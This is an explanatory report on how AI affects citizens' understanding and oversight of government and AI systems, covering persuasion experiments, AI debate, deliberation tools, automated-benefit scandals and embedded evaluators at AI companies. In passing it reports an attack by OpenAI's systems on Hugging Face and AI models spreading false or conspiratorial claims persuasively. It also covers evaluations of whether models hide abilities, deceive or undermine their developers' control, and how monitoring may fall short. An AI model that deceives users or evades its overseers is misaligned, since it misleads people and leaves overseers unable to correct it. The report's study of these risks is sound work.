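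Information also seems to be what changes minds about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model that presented facts without trying to persuade reduced belief in conspiracies about as much as one that tried to persuade. A model that had to persuade without evidence had much less effect.

Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. By this definition, a chatbot that wins people over by offering more facts is persuading them, and voters might learn something from it.

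But people can reject a bad reason only if they can recognise it, and Hackenburg's participants mostly couldn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones, so asking users whether they feel better informed is a poor way to judge chatbots. An earlier experiment in *Science* found that the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

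Developers can limit how well AI assistants promote false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and participants rated the one promoting the conspiracy as more informative. But telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections undid the damage done by the conspiracy-promoting version. Users, however, usually can't see what instructions a company has given its model.

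Talking to AI can also make people less sure of their political beliefs. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen their beliefs had no effect. Some people are too confident, so a little doubt might improve their judgement, but not if it affects sound and unsound beliefs equally.

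### Does it happen outside experiments?

People who take part in an experiment have agreed to sit through a political argument, which few would do in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a more realistic situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). For eight weeks, 3,160 people used a chatbot for whatever they liked. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

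Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed support for the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have a political argument. Tadepalli goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), arguing that if AI were as persuasive in real life as in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results.

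Chatbots may be changing votes, but too few for anyone to detect. In a referendum that would otherwise end 50.4% to 49.6%, moving one voter in a hundred from the winning side to the other would reverse the result, and nobody could tell from the count that a chatbot was responsible. Campaigns have also only just started using AI to contact voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some tried AI text messages before the 2026 American midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters.

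The 21-point effect may also be more relevant than it seems, because a voter may start an open conversation herself, without being tricked into it, by asking which side of a referendum has the better case. The answer would probably affect her much more than a stray remark would while she was planning a holiday.

Even large effects on opinion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would therefore do best to reach voters in the last few days before an election, when opponents and journalists have the least time to correct a false claim.

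### Two models argue and a person decides

If people can't tell when one chatbot is wrong, a second one might point out the error. In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a person who knows less than the models do picks the winner. The researchers wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but a citizen who has to judge an official decision has a similar problem.

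In the benefit example, one model would argue that the agency was right to cut the payment, pointing to a deposit three times the usual size. Another would argue that the cut was wrong because the deposit covers three months, citing the dates on the payslips. The judge would only have to read three dates to decide between them, and wouldn't need to know how the agency's software works.

Debate should favour the truth if it is easier to expose a false argument than to defend it. If one model presents a 20-step calculation with a mistake in step 13, the other can point the judge to that step. This fails when the judge can't check even that one step, or when an argument is so complicated that the honest model can't find the flaw.

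The best-known early result was encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that the debating models had read but the judges had not. The debaters could quote from the story, and software verified the quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. When weaker models acted as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

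The debaters in that experiment had a text that the judge couldn't read. Carro, Mester and colleagues review later research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and report that without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges answering on their own. Salman Rahman and colleagues found in 2025 that people judged contested claims about Covid-19 more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser, by up to about ten percentage points.

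Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific subjects that few would know much about, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Participants picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, which might be arguing for either side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

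The judges' 57.6% accuracy after a debate is not impressive, since guessing would give 50%. They had also started well below 50%, so part of the improvement may have come from some judges guessing again. The percentages fit a group of about 90 people. If that was the group's size, the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

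It is also uncertain whether judges understood more or just picked the better debater. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some people a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This test comes closest to measuring mechanism knowledge, since many of the questions were about how things work.

Debate seems most promising when the judge can't easily read a record, such as a long benefit file, but the models can read it and quote it reliably. The agency would have to give both models the file, and somebody would have to confirm that the quotations were real. A voter who asks two chatbots whether the minister is competent has no such file and nobody to check the quotations, and might just prefer the livelier chatbot.

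### AI as a member of the meeting

AI can also help people reason with each other. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known system for this, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selects the one with the broadest support. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a new one.

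Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement but did not measure understanding. Group members never spoke to each other, so a farmer could accept a statement on food prices without hearing how a shop worker manages on her wages. If Dewey was right about how citizens learn, a system that replaces discussion between them might identify what they agree on without teaching them much.

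Some simpler tools support discussions between people. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that follows a chatroom, identifies missing arguments and adds them. The bot widened the range of views, even when participants knew it was AI. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected with an AI system's help before joining a group. Their opinions moved in the same direction as everyone else's, but at a different stage of the process.

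An experiment in Finland may soon show whether such tools help people learn. In April 2026, 470 students at the University of Turku met online in 86 small groups to recommend rules for using AI in their studies (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*). AI helped some groups learn about the subject, helped others combine their views, and helped others do both, while the rest had no AI help (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*). The researchers surveyed students before and after to measure what they had learned, but have so far reported only the recommendations and the students' opinions of the event. One of the students' main messages was that AI should not replace their own thinking.

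AI may also discourage people from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising arguments and checking facts, and randomly attributed each task to AI or to a person. Respondents were more willing to take part when a person did the work (47.4%) than when AI did (40.0%). They also expected a worse discussion with AI. Among those with little interest in taking part, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% preferred dealing with people.

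These answers were about hypothetical events. People who have used Stanford's automated platform rate it as highly as human moderators, but they had already agreed to attend. The reluctance was strongest among people who saw AI as a risk to society. Suppose an organiser invites 100 people, half of them wary of AI, and 30% of the wary accept, compared with 50% of the rest. Only 15 of the 40 participants (37.5%) would be wary. This would hardly affect a panel on a local airport, but it would badly distort one on whether a welfare agency should use AI. Organisers could correct for it by asking people's views on AI when they sign up, or could keep human moderators for that subject.

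### Who controls the answers?

A few companies decide how the most popular chatbots respond. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a campaign could use the same persuasive AI, its owner could give one side an advantage by choosing which positions the model will argue for. They also say that cheap persuasion could help a small charity or a claimants' group compete with richer opponents. Whether it does will depend partly on the prices and rules set by the AI companies.

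Owners differ in what they let their models do. In Costello's experiments, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, while other leading models complied. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The models in DeliberationBench differed much less in their effects, perhaps because nobody had told them to win an argument.

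A company can mislead people without promoting a political view. Suppose the firm that supplied the welfare agency's system also runs the chatbot the mother consults. The chatbot might explain the cut accurately and give the right deadline, but not mention that 60% of appeals succeed. She could check every sentence it wrote and still not learn the fact most likely to persuade her to appeal. The persuasion experiments don't cover this case, because they measure changes of opinion and she may have no opinion about the agency.

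Reliance on a few models is risky even when their owners are honest. The jury theorem implies that millions of voters who take an answer from one source are no more likely to be right than the source is. Asking a second chatbot helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each of two models gives the wrong appeal deadline 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. But if both learned the deadline from the same outdated web page, both could be wrong almost 10% of the time, and the mother would trust the date more because the two answers matched. She would do better to check the agency's letter, if it gives the deadline.

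## Can watchdogs and experts understand AI on citizens' behalf?

The mother in the benefit example can ask a chatbot what her letter means, but the chatbot can't inspect the welfare agency's records. For that, citizens depend on intermediaries such as auditors, journalists, courts and associations, which examine a system and report to citizens on it. An auditor with access to the records can learn far more than a voter about how a system works and whom it harms. But the voter still has to decide whether to believe the auditor, and somebody in power has to act on the findings.

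### Trusting people who know more

Even scientists take most of what they know from other people. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment required so much work in so many specialities that no single author could have checked all of it, so each had to trust the others. Hardwig concluded that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence, if there is good reason to think someone else has it. He remarked more than once that he himself believed many things for which he had no evidence, as Almassi notes in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007).

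Hardwig called such trust blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether it has to be. He imagines you sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. So you can judge a speaker without knowing the subject. Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence for choosing between two rival experts: their arguments and how well they answer each other, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before.

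Suppose the welfare agency's chief analyst says that 6% of last year's 10,000 benefit cuts were wrong, and a university statistician says about 15%. The analyst counted the 600 households that won an appeal. The statistician drew 200 cuts at random, reassessed them by hand and found 30 mistakes, which suggests a true rate between 10% and 20%. A voter with no training can still ask each expert to respond to the other. If the statistician points out that nobody checked the 9,000 cuts that were never appealed, and the analyst only repeats his figure, the voter has reason to doubt the analyst. She can also ask who employs him and whether the forecasts he made last year came true.

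Counting experts helps only if they think independently. Goldman's reasoning comes down to a ratio:

P(second expert agrees | first is right) ÷ P(second expert agrees | first is wrong).

If a consultant would agree with the analyst 90% of the time when the analyst is right and 30% of the time when the analyst is wrong, the consultant is three times as likely to agree when the analyst is right. A voter who thought the analyst equally likely to be right or wrong should therefore be 75% confident that the analyst is right after hearing the consultant agree. If the consultant would agree either way, because the software supplier is a client, the voter learns nothing from the agreement.

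The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) gives a similar list in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, and thinks anyone with a secondary education and web access could use it. She adds that responsible experts let others check their work and respond to criticism instead of repeating refuted claims. She also advises lay people to look for a consensus among experts. That test works well for climate change, which thousands of scientists study using published data. It is much less useful for one agency's AI system, which perhaps a dozen people have examined, most of them employees of the agency or its supplier.

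The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that such tests won't reliably lead a novice from doubt to a better-justified judgement. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts the experts themselves, because studies have found that they share most of the biases of novices and often judge no better under uncertainty. This is a serious problem when experts forecast what future AI will do, but it matters less when they count wrongful cuts in a random sample, since another expert can repeat the count.

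A competent expert can still be untrustworthy. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) argues that expertise gives people power over those who rely on them, so a trustworthy expert must respond to those people as well as know the subject. Voters can apply these tests with little or no mechanism knowledge, but they need to know who works for whom and who has checked whose work, which is close to accountability knowledge.

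### Patrols and fire alarms

None of this helps if no expert has looked at the system. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways a legislature can find out what agencies are doing. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature inspects a sample of their work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions, complain and go to court, and it steps in when they do. Critics had accused the US Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members of Congress sensibly preferred alarms, which took less of their time and let them take credit for helping people who had complained.

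Random audits and appeals catch different mistakes. Suppose an auditor reassesses 50 of the 10,000 cuts, chosen at random. If 6% of all cuts are wrong, the auditor will find at least one mistake with probability 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. If only ten of the 10,000 are wrong, the probability falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. But the ten affected households know their own circumstances. If each has a 10% chance of appealing, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

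Oversight that relies on complaints works only if the people affected know that something has gone wrong, can find out where to complain, and get an answer from someone with the power to investigate. A public register of algorithms may help with the first two conditions but can't guarantee the third.

### Four failures of automated government

Governments and public bodies have already made serious mistakes with automated systems. Of the four cases here, only the Dutch one involved machine learning. The others used fixed rules or ordinary accounting software, so the complexity of modern AI can't explain why those mistakes lasted so long.

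The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters. It interpreted the law so strictly that a family might have to return all 10,000 euros it had received in a year if it couldn't prove it had paid 300 euros of its own share of the costs. From 2013 a machine-learning model helped choose which claims to examine. For part of that time, one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who reviewed claims with high risk scores didn't learn why the model had picked those claims.

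Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed in 2014 that the authority had stopped payments to many families who used the same childminding agency, which her husband ran. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority, and one of the authority's legal advisers recommended compensation, but her superiors ignored the advice. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019. Two journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry found "unprecedented injustice". The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

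Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. For example, a woman might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system would count 500 dollars of income in each of those fortnights. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above 100, it would calculate an overpayment of 200 dollars a fortnight and bill her for 2,600 dollars she didn't owe.

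Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this averaging didn't fit the law. By January 2017, people who had received demands were publishing their stories through the #NotMyDebt campaign. That March a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, but the tribunal didn't publish such decisions and the government didn't appeal, so the scheme continued. The government ended averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

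In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she didn't reply within ten days, it could rule that she had committed fraud without any official looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and could take it from her wages or tax refund. Claimants and their lawyers drew attention to the problem and sued in federal court in 2015. The state stopped the fully automated findings that year. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. The state wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and many waited until the 2020s for compensation.

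Britain's Post Office is owned by the state, but independent sub-postmasters run most of its branches. In 1999 it began to introduce Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made it look as if cash was missing from a branch. In one case, the screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. The Post Office made sub-postmasters pay for such shortfalls and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

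Alan Bates, who ran a Post Office branch in Wales, reported problems with its Horizon software in 2000 and lost his contract three years later. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. The Post Office kept insisting that the software was sound until Bates and 554 others won a High Court judgment in December 2019 that it had contained many bugs. Most convictions remained until 2024, when parliament quashed them a few months after a television drama made the scandal famous.

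| Failure | Main source of the error | People harmed | From first complaints to official correction | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Harsh reading of the law, with a biased risk model | Over 40,000 parents | About 5 years | Journalists, members of parliament and a lawyer |
| Robodebt | Averaging a year's income | About 433,000 | About 3 years | A test case in court |
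| MiDAS | Treating mismatches and silence as fraud | About 40,000 | About 2 years | A lawsuit and outside pressure |
| Horizon | Software bugs that created false shortfalls | Over 900 convicted, and thousands more who lost money | About 19 years | A lawsuit by 555 people |

### Did the victims lack knowledge or power?

Nobody tested what the victims of these systems understood, but the record of each case suggests that they lacked the power to change the decisions. Robodebt's victims quickly worked out how it calculated their debts. Anyone who had been unemployed for half the year could see what was wrong with spreading her annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. The scheme still ran for almost three more years, because the government could keep sending demands whether or not people understood them. The mother in the benefit example would be in the same position if she correctly explained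 the back pay to a helpline that couldn't change the decision.

Dutch parents often didn't know what they had done wrong, even though they had tried to find out. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In Michigan, claimants who never saw the questionnaire didn't know that the state had accused them or that their time to answer was running out. This is the most basic knowledge people need to hold a state to account, and a civics course would not have given it to them.

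Knowing how the system worked mattered most in the Horizon case. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which became important evidence in the High Court. But Bates could not have found out what was in it by learning more about computers. The sub-postmasters needed a judge who could order disclosure and an investor willing to pay their lawyers. The Post Office settled for nearly £58 million, most of which went on the costs of the case.

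These people mainly lacked power and a fair hearing, but they also lacked knowledge of the software's effects that only a group could collect. Post Office staff told many callers that nobody else was having problems, so they each wondered whether they had made a mistake or an employee was stealing. A list of all unexplained shortfalls would have shown a pattern that nobody could see from a single branch. Someone comparing the number of prosecutions before and after 1999 might have suspected the software without reading any of its code.

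Watchdogs that understood the problem but had no power did not help much either. The Dutch ombudsman could recommend changes but not order them, and Carney's rulings helped only the people whose cases he heard. In 2012, under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to examine Horizon. They reported serious concerns about the Post Office's handling of the cases, and the Post Office ended their contract in 2015.

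These four scandals came to light only because a fire alarm eventually worked, so they may make fire alarms look more effective than they are. A benefit cut or a criminal charge is hard to miss, but patrols are needed to find harm that people can't notice, such as an unfair ranking by a hiring program.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

Developers of the most advanced AI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give such evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Earlier evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses problems that arise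 while a company is training a model or using it internally. One such problem was an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, began working in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't make all its evidence public, because some would help criminals or competitors, and that evaluators are meant to examine it on the public's behalf.

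In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

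| Assessor and company | What it examines | Limits on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's systems and safety work, with access much like an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, over four months | OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be cut, and must confirm what its staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
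| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of its kind | Public reports, subject to OpenAI's rules on confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

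The companies' power to remove evidence is less damaging if readers know when it has been used. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is essential. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can report when the company refuses to confirm what an employee said. Transluce will also give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the management will see material that the public can't.

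Who pays watchdogs also matters, as Second Sight's experience shows. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and desks and must approve Transluce's staff. METR relies on donations. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

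An assessor can be close to a company without taking its money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because METR itself has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rules for financial auditors would forbid many such ties. METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. But Gyges's other main objection, that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers and has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it, is still valid.

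The outside auditors the White House has announced may not have much more power. In September 2026 Anthropic and other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, while minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Companies may therefore choose their auditors before those standards exist, and the auditors may worry about being rehired.

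All these assessors look for dangerous behaviour by advanced models. None of them would notice that a welfare agency had mistaken three months' wages for a pay rise. Citizens still depend on ordinary audit offices, ombudsmen and courts to catch errors like that.

### What an outside assessor can establish

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. For misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, the argument rests on a chain of claims, including that the models probably couldn't hide strong abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's monitoring would probably catch many harmful actions in time. Claude, the model Anthropic was assessing, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review.

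Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They still agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The main reason for reassurance will therefore weaken as models become more capable.

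The reviewers could also compare the public report with a fuller internal version. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. A voter couldn't have discovered this from the published report.

But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from what Anthropic had written. They couldn't test the monitoring themselves or look for incidents that Anthropic had missed, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut parts of it. METR says it did neither, but readers can't verify that.

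METR learned more when it had more access, but the public did not always. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said in its public report that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that it had passed that level. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

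METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. Such assessments can be published with less redaction. When METR examined four companies earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it reported that almost nothing important to its conclusions was missing from the public version.

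Ajeya Cotra works at METR, and in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) she argues that outsiders should be able to judge METR's work. She says that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies can't easily get away with choosing friendly ones. She also thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify. Without the evidence, the public can apply only some of Goldman's tests to METR. It can ask about METR's interests, reputation and record, but it can't follow much of the argument. Readers of these reports learn something about risk (effects knowledge) and about who withheld what (accountability knowledge), but no study has tested how much they take in.

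### A proof that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure of a result without understanding it or trusting whoever found it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about a function that begins as the sum

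ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and that mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. It states that wherever this function is zero and the real part of s lies between 0 and 1, that real part is exactly one half. This tells mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed.

The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Nobody had to, because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

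People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement by reading the few lines that define the function and state the hypothesis, because a perfect proof of a slightly different statement would be worthless. They also have to trust the kernel that checks the proof, but it is short enough for experts to inspect, and others can write a second checker to test the same proof. A mathematician can therefore be certain of the result without any idea why it is true.

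Most public decisions have no such check, because people don't agree on what would have to be proved. A computer could have proved that Robodebt's software correctly divided every yearly income by 26, but the scheme would still have been unlawful because the rule itself was wrong. Even with the right rule, a proof can't establish that the data are true. If an employer reports three months' wages as one month's pay, the software can apply the law correctly to false data. A claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe also depends on evidence about how it will behave in new situations, which can't be derived from the rules of arithmetic. A proof also can't settle whether 15 wrongful cuts in a hundred are too many.

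However, a program can check parts of a decision if someone writes down exactly what must always be true. For example, it could verify that no benefit is cut until the agency has sent a letter naming the income it used, the appeal body and the deadline. In Michigan, a similar rule could have blocked every automated finding of fraud where the claimant had not opened the questionnaire. The state could have enforced that rule without anyone understanding the rest of the system, but a legislator or a judge would first have had to decide that failing to respond does not count as admitting fraud.
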